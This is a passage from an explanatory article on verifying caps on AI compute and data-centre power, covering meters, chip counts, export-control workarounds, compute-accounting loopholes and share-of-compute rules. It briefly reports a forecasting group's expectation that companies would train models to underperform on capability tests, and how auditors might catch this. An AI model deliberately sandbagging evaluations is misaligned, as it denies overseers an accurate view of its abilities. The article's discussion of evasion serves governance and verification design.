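# Verifying caps on AI compute and power: what the monitoring party can measure

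## What the monitoring party can see, and what it must infer

A compute cap limits how much computing an AI developer may do, in total or on one project such as training a single model. A power cap limits how much electricity the developer's data centres may draw. Researchers have proposed both because advanced AI systems need large numbers of specialised chips, and chips are easier to track than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. There are also few firms that can make these chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

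Every cap involves an *operator*, whose compute or power it limits, and a *monitor*, which checks compliance. The monitor might be a government agency, a rival state or an auditor. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calls the two parties the Prover and the Verifier, as do many later papers. A cap often limits one quantity while the monitor's instruments measure another.

### A cap in operations and a meter in joules

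Suppose an operator is allowed to perform no more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in a quarter, and the monitor's only instrument is an electricity meter on the cable that feeds the data centre. At the end of the quarter, the meter has recorded 1,000 megawatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10¹² joules. The monitor must infer from this reading whether the operator kept to the cap.

To convert joules to operations, the monitor must divide by the energy used per operation, which varies even on a single chip. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre AI chip, depending mostly on the kind of number the chip was multiplying. At 19.5 picojoules, the quarter's electricity is enough for about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, under a fifth of the cap. At 0.786, it is enough for about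 4.6 × 10²⁴, more than four times the cap. Both totals are consistent with the electricity reading, so a monitor that assumes 4 picojoules would find the operator within the cap, while one that assumes 2 would find that it had done nearly twice the permitted work.

These totals also assume that all the electricity went to chips at work, when some of it went to cooling, power conversion and idle machines. Kimpson and colleagues put the whole relation in one line:

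P = rF + P₀

Here P is the power the site draws, F the rate of operations, r the energy per operation, and P₀ the power drawn by everything else. The meter measures P but not r, F or P₀ separately, and the operator influences all three by choosing the workload, the clock speeds and the idle states of the machines. Many low-energy operations can draw the same power as a few high-energy ones. Adding up the readings over the quarter does not help, because the monitor then has one energy total and three unknowns (the number of operations, their average energy and the overhead). It must get two of them from other sources.

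The UN board describes tamper-detecting power meters that could remotely attest to each chip's energy use and to their own integrity, but it notes that even these meters cannot show what the chip is computing.

In this example, the number of operations is the *target quantity*, the quantity the cap is meant to limit. The energy at the meter is the *measured quantity*. The energy per operation is the *conversion factor*, which is used to estimate the target quantity from the measured quantity.

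### Units of work, capacity and electricity

People use "compute" for computing work, for the capacity to do that work, and sometimes for the hardware, so a cap has to specify which one it limits. The usual unit of work is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, but 10²⁴ FLOP is an amount of work and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a speed. AI chips also do a lot of arithmetic on whole numbers, which does not strictly count as FLOP. US Executive Order 14110, which for a time required reports on very large training runs, covered both kinds of arithmetic by counting "integer or floating-point operations".

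Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy, measured in joules or watt-hours, is that rate added up over time. The site in the example used 1,000 megawatt-hours in about 2,190 hours, so it drew about 460 kilowatts on average. A cap on power alone does not limit the total work a site can do, because the operator can run it for longer.

The *number format* is how a chip stores each number, mainly how many bits it uses. Shorter formats are less precise and much faster. The A100's published peak rates are 19.5 trillion operations per second in 32-bit floating point, 312 trillion in 16-bit, and 624 trillion in 8-bit integers. A cap on "operations" that doesn't specify a format therefore counts a 32-bit floating-point operation the same as an 8-bit integer one, even though the chip's peak rate is 32 times higher for the latter.

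A *chip-hour* is one chip present for one hour, busy or not. *Utilisation* is the share of the chips' peak capacity that the operations actually performed take up over the same time. The four are connected by simple multiplication:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

In 16-bit arithmetic, 10²⁴ operations take about 890,000 A100 chip-hours at full utilisation and about 2.2 million at 40%. Analysts often add up different chips by converting them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of NVIDIA H100s (the A100's successor) with the same peak rate. By 16-bit peak rate, an A100 is roughly a third of an H100-equivalent. The ratio between two chips' peak rates can change with the number format, so whoever sets a cap in H100-equivalents should specify which peak rate it uses.

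*Hardware operations* are everything the chips execute, including repeated work. *Model FLOP* are the arithmetic that the training or inference algorithm requires, however the hardware carries it out. Developers often have chips recompute intermediate results instead of keeping them in memory, and a run that crashes has to redo some of its work. Both raise the hardware count without changing the model FLOP. Electricity use follows hardware operations, since every executed operation uses energy. A rule about "training compute" may well mean model FLOP, in which case even a perfect conversion from joules would give the monitor a count of hardware operations instead.

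### Four ways a monitor can hold a number

To check a cap, the monitor needs to know how many chips ran, for how many hours, in which number format, at what utilisation, and perhaps for what purpose. How far each value can be trusted depends on how the monitor obtained it.

The monitor can *directly read* some values, using its own instrument or inspector. The standard examples are energy at a meter and the number of chips in a hall. A reading counts as direct only if the operator cannot alter it. The utilisation counters and clocks built into a chip do not meet this condition, because, as Kimpson and colleagues point out, they sit on silicon the operator controls and no tamper-resistant way of reading them exists yet. For now, a utilisation figure from a chip's own counter is therefore only a claim by the operator.

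The monitor can *infer* other values through a conversion factor, but the result is only as reliable as the factor. A published peak rate is a fairly good factor because chips in a given format cannot exceed it, so chip-hours multiplied by the peak rate give an upper bound on operations. Energy per operation is a poor factor because it varies 25-fold. Inferring the kind of work is harder still. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that sorting workloads by power consumption is probably difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise them, though it might become feasible if the monitor had temporary access to the code and could learn what each real workload looks like.

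For other values, the operator makes a *declaration* of what ran and the monitor confirms it. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the monitor runs a sample of the listed work again in a data centre that both sides trust, which is called *re-execution*. If the monitor confirms the sample, the operator must then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. In Shavit's design, the chips' firmware occasionally saves a copy of the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) held in memory, and the operator keeps a full transcript of each training run. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and check that the transcripts would have produced the saved weights.

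The rest is *declared and taken on trust*. Kimpson and colleagues explicitly assume that the declared computation really ran, which a power meter cannot confirm. The monitoring party often has to take the purpose of a computation on trust too. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) mentions in passing that some plans from 2026 would hold research to under 20% of compute. A party monitoring such a rule would need some way to confirm which jobs were research. The UN board holds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

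A monitor can verify a cap if it can read, infer or confirm every value the rule needs, and if the remaining error is small relative to the cap. If the monitor takes any of those values on trust, the cap is not verifiable, even if the value is plausible.

An electricity meter alone is too imprecise, because the number of operations the monitor can infer from it ranges from a fifth of the cap to more than four times the cap. At a smaller site, an inspector could instead count 200 A100s and make sure that the number does not change all quarter. Even if every chip did 8-bit arithmetic at its published peak for all 2,190 hours, the total would be about 9.8 × 10²³ operations, just under the cap, so the inspector needs no meter and no declaration from the operator. With 1,000 A100s, the same calculation gives 4.9 × 10²⁴, and the count alone cannot show whether the operator stayed under the cap.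 In 16-bit arithmetic, for instance, the operator would break the cap at any utilisation above about 41%. The monitor therefore needs both the format and the utilisation, and must get them from the operator and find a way to confirm them.

### Who can read what

The answer also changes with the monitor. The table sets out what five kinds of monitor can typically learn about one data centre.

| Monitor | Reads directly | Can infer | Needs the operator's declaration for |
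|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state without access | Buildings, cooling plant and power lines, from satellite images | Rough power capacity; very roughly, the number of chips | Chips installed, hours run, operations, purpose |
| Domestic regulator with a right of entry | Chips in the hall; energy at its own meter | An upper bound on operations from chip-hours | Number format, utilisation, model FLOP, purpose |
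| Grid operator | Power and energy at the grid connection | Whether the site runs near full load | On-site generation, type of chip, operations |
| Cloud provider | Chips each customer rented, and for how long | An upper bound on each customer's operations | What the customer ran, and what it rented elsewhere |
| Embedded auditor | What the auditor observes on site; the code and job records open to staff | Operations per job, from the code | Accuracy of the records; work outside the systems the auditor can open |

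A rival state has the least information. Harack, Trager and colleagues say in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellite imagery and intelligence work can show the broad shape of another state's activities, such as its investment in compute or power infrastructure, but that outsiders can't reliably get detailed knowledge of its computations. In the hall with 200 chips, a domestic inspector can establish compliance by counting, but a foreign analyst who sees only the roof cannot. The grid operator has an exact energy figure but must still infer compute from it. If the foreign state wins the right to send inspectors, it gains the access described in the regulator's row of the table. Scher and Thiergart rely heavily on such access. Most of the technical methods they survey need years of development, but physical access can often substitute for them, and inspectors could start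 counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

Domestic regulators also have the advantage of legal power. Shavit notes that they can require companies to keep records and can bring civil or criminal penalties against violators. These powers make it riskier for a company to submit a false declaration, but a declaration is still not a measurement.

Cloud providers are useful because they already know from their ordinary business who rented which chips and for how long. The UN board describes a scheme in which developers notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider checks the notification before granting access to large amounts of compute. The board also notes that a developer can avoid this check by renting capacity in another jurisdiction.

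The embedded auditor is the newest of the five, at least in AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to each leading AI company, modeled on bank supervisors, and calls this the key step for making any commitment on pace verifiable. Amodei heads the AI developer Anthropic, so this is a company's own account of how outsiders should check it. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Such an auditor is probably the best placed to confirm number formats, model FLOP and purpose, but only inside a company that grants access.

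None of the five gives a complete picture from one site. Scher and Thiergart warn that several modest clusters, of 5,000 chips each for example, could carry out a large training run together. Verifying a cap on a training run therefore also requires knowing how much work was done elsewhere, which no instrument at a single data centre can measure. Shavit proposes tracking chips through the supply chain so that an operator cannot acquire more than it declares.

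Estimates of how far this is from working between states vary widely. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The UN board reports expert estimates for verification hardware that rival states could rely on, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

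The question became practical in 2026, when the July open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for tools to pace AI development and Amodei's essays took up the phrase. At the start of December 2026, no cap on compute between states appears to be in force. The United States and China agreed in September on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither comes with a verification mechanism (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Their leaders' agreement in November concerns human involvement in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Amodei concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable, Hsiao reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026).

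## Choosing the quantity to cap

People who propose compute caps mostly worry about what the next AI models will be able to do. That can't be measured directly, so drafters have to cap something else. The options range from the number of chips in a building, which an inspector can count, to the test scores of a finished model. Test scores are more closely related to the danger, but they are available only after the model has been trained, and they depend partly on how the operator prepared it for the test.

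| Quantity | Who can read it | What the monitor still needs to know | What changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | An inspector in the hall | Speed of each chip | New chips are faster |
| Total peak performance | The same inspector, using the makers' specifications | Hours run and utilisation | Better software raises utilisation |
| Chip-hours | A cloud provider; elsewhere, mostly the operator | Speed and utilisation | Both of the above |
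| Operations in one training run | Nobody directly | What counts as part of the run | Better algorithms get more from each operation |
| Share of compute by purpose | An auditor inside the company | The purpose of each job; total compute | The operator's stock of chips grows |
| Capability of the model | Evaluators with access to the model | How test scores relate to danger | New tools make the same model more capable |

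### Chips and their combined performance

A chip count is the easiest figure to check, but it also goes out of date most easily, because an operator can replace old chips with faster ones without changing the count. It also lumps together very different devices. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* takes issue with a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream chips". That total would include the controllers in cars and washing machines, which are no use for training a language model.

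A cap on total peak performance deals with this by adding up the speeds of the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction, has drafted a treaty that uses this quantity to decide which clusters need monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require states to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and open it to inspectors. It defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a *total processing performance* (TPP) of 15,824. TPP is the peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input, so a chip that does 8-bit arithmetic exactly twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic has the same TPP in both formats.

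The threshold of 16 H100s follows from the treaty's limits on training. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the point at which a training run would need approval. They need two years to reach 10²⁴, above which the treaty would ban the run. An unmonitored cluster could therefore complete small training runs, but a banned one would take impractically long. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would exceed the threshold by accident.

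An operator might try to combine several small clusters. Scher and colleagues therefore treat chips as one cluster if they share a site, work on a job together, or are in machines connected by links that carry more than 25 gigabits per second. They also limit an undeclared cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount on 16 H100s. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says a monitor can examine the same three properties (speed, memory and connections).

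The difficulty is finding clusters this small. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that a monitor probably can't reliably detect clusters of 16 H100s. An inspector can measure the quantity well enough in a known building, but the limit also depends on there being no clusters in buildings the inspector doesn't know about.

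### Chips built to fit the export limits

US export controls provide the best evidence of what happens when a limit applies to a published specification. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, began requiring a licence to sell China any chip with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By November, NVIDIA was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400. It then slowed the H100's links to 400 to make the H800. The H800 kept the H100's peak speed for AI arithmetic, so its TPP was more than three times the 4,800 threshold, but its slower links allowed NVIDIA to export it.

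The slower links were a handicap, but good engineers could work around them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and Scher and colleagues describe V3 as near the state of the art in August 2025. BIS dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023 and added new ones, including a licence requirement for some chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368.

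If a rule uses two or three specifications to represent a chip's usefulness in training, the chip's designer, who controls all of them, will reduce whichever one affects performance least. An operator under a compute cap may not design chips, but it chooses which ones to buy, and chip makers will compete to supply chips that fit the cap.

Limits on individual chips also leave the buyer free to acquire more of them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, has proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of US capacity to prevent "death by a thousand sub‐threshold chips". No outsider could currently verify such a cap. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips bought, smuggled, made in China and rented abroad, and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk is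 confident in that figure only to within an order of magnitude.

ChinaTalk's companion demand-side analysis started instead from the work that Chinese AI services must be doing, and also got 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the second estimate assumes that 20% of all the chips are at work at a given moment, and the author considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. Over that range, the same workload implies between 1.9 and 5.6 million H100-equivalents. A cap at 10% of US capacity would also rise as American companies build, so it would limit China's compute relative to the US but not the absolute amount.

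BIS has since moved towards limiting combined performance. Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that on 16 November 2026 the agency posted an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute. A data centre that won't answer questions about its customers counts as a potential violator. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the rental records, since BIS can't see who is using a server abroad. ChinaTalk is uncertain whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

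### Chip-hours

Performance limits restrict how fast an operator can compute. To restrict how much it computes in a quarter, a drafter can cap chip-hours, which cloud providers already have in their billing records. Where a company owns its chips, an inspector who counts them can establish only the maximum possible chip-hours, which assumes every chip runs for the whole quarter. To establish a lower figure, the inspector needs the company's logs or another measurement, such as power use.

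DeepSeek's V3 shows how loosely chip-hours constrain the number of operations. The company reported about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours for the model, enough for about 10²⁵ operations at the chips' 16-bit peak or about 2 × 10²⁵ at their 8-bit peak. Scher and colleagues put the actual figure at 3 × 10²⁴. A monitor with only chip-hour records, even perfect ones, could not have ruled out a run almost seven times as large.

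The gap comes from the number format and from utilisation, both of which the operator influences. Well-tuned training runs typically achieve 35 to 50% of peak (Meta reported 38 to 43% for its Llama 3.1 405B model), while less carefully tuned runs can fall to 10 or 20%. A chip-hour cap gives the operator a strong incentive to write more efficient software, which is legitimate and increases the compute possible under the cap. The monitoring party can't rely on the chips' own counters, because the operator controls them. The measurement could run inside a protected area of the processor, but *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that attackers have repeatedly broken into commercial versions of these areas.

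A careful monitor would use the upper bound calculated from the hardware's peak speed, even though it is several times higher than the compute actually used. This works if the cap is far above what honest operators need.

### Operations in a single training run

Legislators have mostly chosen to count training operations. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, describes a US Senate bill, S. 5493, that would freeze every system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new federal department had issued safety rules.

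*(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) makes the case for using training compute as the measure. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and an operator can't easily cut the compute without making the model worse. Developers plan large runs carefully, so they can calculate the number before they start. Cloud providers could check that a customer's total use is consistent with that number without seeing the model or its data. However, Heim recommends the threshold as a trigger for closer examination, where a wrong estimate leads to an unnecessary evaluation. MIRI wants to use it as a prohibition, which requires much better measurement.

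The MIRI agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (the "Strict Threshold") and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² (the "Monitored Threshold") and 10²⁴. It also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model. This last limit exists because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making large improvements.

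MIRI sets the ban's threshold low, at around a million dollars' worth of training, which is less compute than DeepSeek-R1 used (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligent model would need, so MIRI prefers to err on the side of caution, and it wants a buffer to allow for improvements in algorithms before a treaty takes effect. It calls the choice a gamble. A higher limit would be easier to monitor, since 100,000 chips working on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP are much more conspicuous than 1,000 chips working on one of 10²⁴, but MIRI chose not to give this much weight.

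Someone has to calculate the number of operations in a run, because no instrument measures it. The calculation can use either the model's design and the amount of data or the hardware and its utilisation. Under the MIRI agreement, a developer would submit its code, its data and a FLOP estimate before any run above 10²² FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. To prevent disputes about number formats, Scher and colleagues count the operations as executed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An operator therefore can't lower its total by switching to 4-bit arithmetic.

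A developer can still try to make a training run look smaller by leaving some of the work out of the count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, described in 2025 how much of the compute behind a model may fall outside the official total. In *distillation*, a small model learns to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's performance with 3% of the compute, and rules that count only the small model's training would miss the compute used to train the large one. Generating artificial text for the phi-4 model took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training. The EU counts such text generation, while Executive Order 14110 did not. Developers also train separate models to grade the main model's answers, and the usual totals leave these out too. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*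 that such ambiguities create loopholes in laws that rely on compute thresholds. A definition must also specify whether work that the chips repeat counts twice.

The relationship between operations and capability also changes quickly. MIRI cites researchers who estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, and it suspects that the recent pace is faster. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement about sevenfold. After two years at the average rate, a tenth of the Strict Threshold would be enough to roughly match what the full threshold allows now. The 16 unmonitored H100s that today need two years for a banned run could then produce an equivalent model in under three months. The MIRI agreement therefore also restricts research into algorithms, which is probably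 its most intrusive provision and the hardest to verify.

Epoch AI adds that some operations improve a model far more than others. OpenAI's o1 was probably built by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning. That training likely used less than 10% of the original pre-training compute, but combined with more time to reason about each question, it raised the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 48% to 77%. The extra training would barely change the total counted toward a threshold on training compute.

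### Shares of compute by purpose

A rule could limit the fraction of compute that goes to building stronger models, rather than the total amount of compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed this for the United States in the summer of 2026. Its *How to pace the US frontier* would require leading companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check the figures.

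The economic case is strong because companies could keep earning revenue from their chips, so the rule would cost them less than shutting the same chips down. IFP, a Washington think tank, favours a similar shift of resources from the riskiest research towards deployment and safety if AI-driven research crosses agreed danger thresholds. The rule would also be simple to tighten, and raising the requirement for serving customers to 100% would amount to a pause.

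An outside monitor can't tell what a computation is for. A chip multiplies matrices in the same way whether it is answering a customer's question, testing a model for dangerous behaviour or generating data for the next model. AI Futures Project expects that a regulator would find it very difficult to separate safety research from capabilities research, because the company knows more about its own work and because most research is probably a mixture of the two. The group therefore proposes that auditors check whether the research is published, which they can observe, instead of judging its purpose. A company that used its safety allocation for capabilities research would pay for all the computing and have to publish the results, where its competitors could use them.

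This is clever, but companies would keep their best methods out of any experiment whose code they had to publish, which might make the safety work less useful. The group therefore suggests starting at 5% and allowing some redactions. In its modelling, it assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which doubles the amount the rule nominally leaves for advancing capabilities.

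Serving customers is probably easier to confirm because customers pay for the service and their traffic leaves the building. But a company could have a friendly customer generate training data and send it back. AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers send them, and auditors would also have to check that companies followed these rules.

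*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a later proposal from the same circle, describes the bookkeeping in more detail. Each company would log every job with its chip-hours, owner, code and data, then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. An outside auditor would verify the published totals. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 64% of compute before any limit. Dean and Larsen think the basic version is too weak to withstand companies under pressure to cheat. Two of their biggest worries are work on unlogged computers and mislabeled capabilities jobs. With additional measures, they think the error could fall to about 6%.

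Larsen and Dean (2026) discuss a 15% cap on capabilities research in the post that announced the scheme. If the 6% means six percentage points of the company's total compute, a company that appears to comply could be using 21% of its compute for capabilities research. The 6% is the proposers' own estimate, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

A cap on the share of a company's compute used for research also permits more research as the company's total compute grows, which better auditing wouldn't fix. Companies keep buying chips, and if a company's compute triples, 5% of the new total permits as much research as 15% of the old one did. A company could also enlarge the total by keeping old chips in service for customers. To limit the amount of research, a regulator using shares has to cap the total as well, or lower the share as the total grows.

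AI Futures Project expects that auditors would not be enough between rival states, and calls for hardware such as taps on the network cables. This equipment is still at an early stage. IFP recommends that the US government help create a consortium to prototype verification technology and build a first fully verifiable data centre.

### Capability of the finished model

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do directly. It chose to cap FLOP instead because nobody can be sure what a model can do before training it, and a ban that takes effect after someone has built a dangerous model may come too late.

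A measure that developers can follow during training would partly address this. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for common limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He did not say what the limit should be, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Developers track this sort of prediction error throughout a run, so they could stop as they approached the limit.

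A monitor would still have to link perplexity to real-world abilities. MIRI notes that the underlying prediction error is meaningless without that link. Perplexity also depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into pieces, so an agreement would need to standardize both. Reasoning training of the kind that produced o1 teaches a model to solve problems, which may not make it better at predicting ordinary text.

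Test scores reflect a model's real abilities more closely, but the operator can influence them. AI Futures Project would use an index of many benchmarks to adjust its compute shares, and expects that some companies would train their models to underperform on the tests that matter. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks, which tends to bring out hidden ability, and by searching the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance. Even an accurate score goes out of date. Epoch AI points out that access to coding tools and web search lets a model do much more without additional training.

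One of AI Futures Project's options would let companies use a model in their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule doesn't rely on scores. An auditor can check a date against company records far more easily than measure a capability, but would still have to decide which uses count as AI research.

### From megawatts to operations

Electrical power is a candidate in its own right, and converting it into operations brings together most of the factors above. Take a site that can supply 100 megawatts to its computers, leaving cooling aside. NVIDIA's standard eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Four such servers make a rack of about 41 kilowatts, which agrees with the 40 kilowatts that AI Central's *Some Assembly Required*, a newsletter article, gives for an air-cooled rack of that generation. The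 calculation for 90 days at 40% utilisation is then:

100,000 kW ÷ 1.275 kW per chip ≈ 78,000 chips

78,000 chips × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7.78 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This site would pass MIRI's Strict Threshold about nine hours after starting a run.

The Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's 2026 system, packs 72 chips into a rack that draws 190 to 230 kilowatts. AI Central gives the rack's peak as 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, but that figure is for inference in 4-bit arithmetic, so it can't be compared directly with the H100's. The last row of the table adjusts for this as TPP does, by counting four 4-bit operations as one 16-bit operation.

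| 100 MW for 90 days at 40% utilisation | H100 (2022) | Vera Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, with its share of the server or rack | 1.28 kW | 2.6–3.2 kW |
| Chips | 78,000 | 31,000–38,000 |
| Operations, in the format given | 2.4 × 10²⁶ (16-bit) | 4.9–5.9 × 10²⁷ (4-bit) |
| 16-bit equivalent | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.2–1.5 × 10²⁷ |

On the same electricity, the newer system does 20 to 24 times as many operations, or five to six times as many after the adjustment. The adjusted gain is about 50% a year over four years. A training run that needs 16-bit arithmetic would gain less, because chip designers have concentrated on shorter number formats. A government that set a 100-megawatt limit with H100s in mind would have had to cut it to between 16 and 20 megawatts by 2026 to hold the adjusted figure constant. If algorithms also improve threefold each year, the effective compute available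 under a fixed power limit grows about 4.5-fold each year.

A cap on the number of chips would have loosened even faster, because each Rubin chip has nearly 13 times the TPP of an H100 but draws only 2 to 2.5 times the power. Two Rubin chips exceed MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

Besides the freeze on large models, Heffernan describes a data-centre moratorium bill before Congress, S. 4214. It applies to sites built for dense or liquid-cooled racks once they exceed 20 megawatts, and to any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. At 40% utilisation, 20 megawatts of H100s would reach the freeze bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 19 days. Vera Rubin racks on the same supply would take three to four days if operations were counted in 16-bit equivalents, and less than a day if the law counted every 4-bit operation as one.

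## Checking a limit on a site's electrical power

A government can also cap a site's electrical power without converting it into computing operations. If a data centre may draw no more than 100 megawatts, a meter measures the capped quantity directly. Such a cap limits compute only loosely, but the monitor can check it with equipment that utilities have used for decades. Most of the work is making sure that the meters cover all the electricity the site uses.

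### Boundary, feeds and meters

The drafter of a cap first has to define where the site ends. This question has come up on the grid that PJM Interconnection runs from New Jersey to Chicago, because of plans to put data centres beside power plants. An order by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, FERC (2026), records PJM's view that the boundary of such a data centre should be the "Point of Change in Ownership". That suits billing but is risky for a cap, because an operator could put a hall outside the boundary by transferring it to another company, without changing the wiring. A cap should define the boundary as a line on a map, and should treat neighbouring plots as one site if they share an owner or a power supply.

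Texas's Senate Bill 6, which governs large electricity users, has a similar problem. Its 75-megawatt threshold applies to the "total load at a single site", so a developer could try to present one large site as two neighbouring ones of 70 megawatts each.

Inspectors then list every route by which electricity can enter or leave. A large site may have a main and a reserve grid connection, a private line from a nearby power plant, gas turbines, solar panels, diesel generators and batteries. The total to compare with the cap is:

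consumption = grid imports + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging − exports

A meter at the grid connection measures only the power that the site draws from the grid or sends to it. If a site with a 100-megawatt connection also runs 50 megawatts of gas turbines, it can use 150 megawatts while the grid meter shows 100.

| Metering point | What it reads | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
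| Each grid connection | Electricity bought from or sold to the grid | On-site generation |
| Terminals of each generator | On-site generation | Undeclared generators |
| Each battery's connection, in both directions | Charging and discharging | Small batteries inside server racks |
| Feed to each computing hall | Power that reaches the computers | Cooling plant and losses before the hall |

The hall meters also provide a cross-check. Power entering the site should equal the power going to the halls and the cooling plant, plus a few percent for losses. If the halls and cooling use more than the declared feeds supply, there must be another feed. The check fails if an undeclared generator powers an undeclared hall, since neither is metered. Inspectors have to look for such generators by walking the site and checking its fuel supply. Turbines producing 50 megawatts at 35% efficiency burn about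 330,000 cubic metres of natural gas a day. That requires a pipeline, which the monitor can also meter.

Utilities bill large customers using *revenue-grade* meters, which are very accurate. The American standard ANSI C12.20 sorts these meters into classes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, where the number is roughly the largest percentage error allowed under test conditions at normal loads. The international standard IEC 62053-22 uses the same numbers.

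A meter on a large site can't take the full current and voltage, so it relies on transformers that scale them down, which add their own errors. If a class 0.2 meter is off by up to 0.2%, and the current and voltage transformers by up to 0.3% each, the total error is 0.8% at worst, or about 0.5% if the three errors are independent. On a 100-megawatt site, 0.8% is 800 kilowatts, enough to power about 630 H100s. An error that size hardly matters for checking a 100-megawatt cap, but 630 H100s is about 40 times the size at which MIRI's draft treaty would put a cluster under monitoring.

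Tampering is a bigger risk than ordinary error. Someone who short-circuits the wiring from a current transformer, or enters the wrong scaling ratio in the meter's settings, can make a large load look small. The seals must therefore cover the transformers, the wiring and the settings as well as the meter's case. The monitor should hold the passwords, use its own reference instrument to test each meter, and preferably install a second meter on each feed.

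Inspectors can also read the capacity marked on the site's main transformers, which gives them a check that doesn't depend on the meter. If all the site's power passes through transformers rated for a total of 60 megawatts, the site can't draw 100 megawatts for long.

### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

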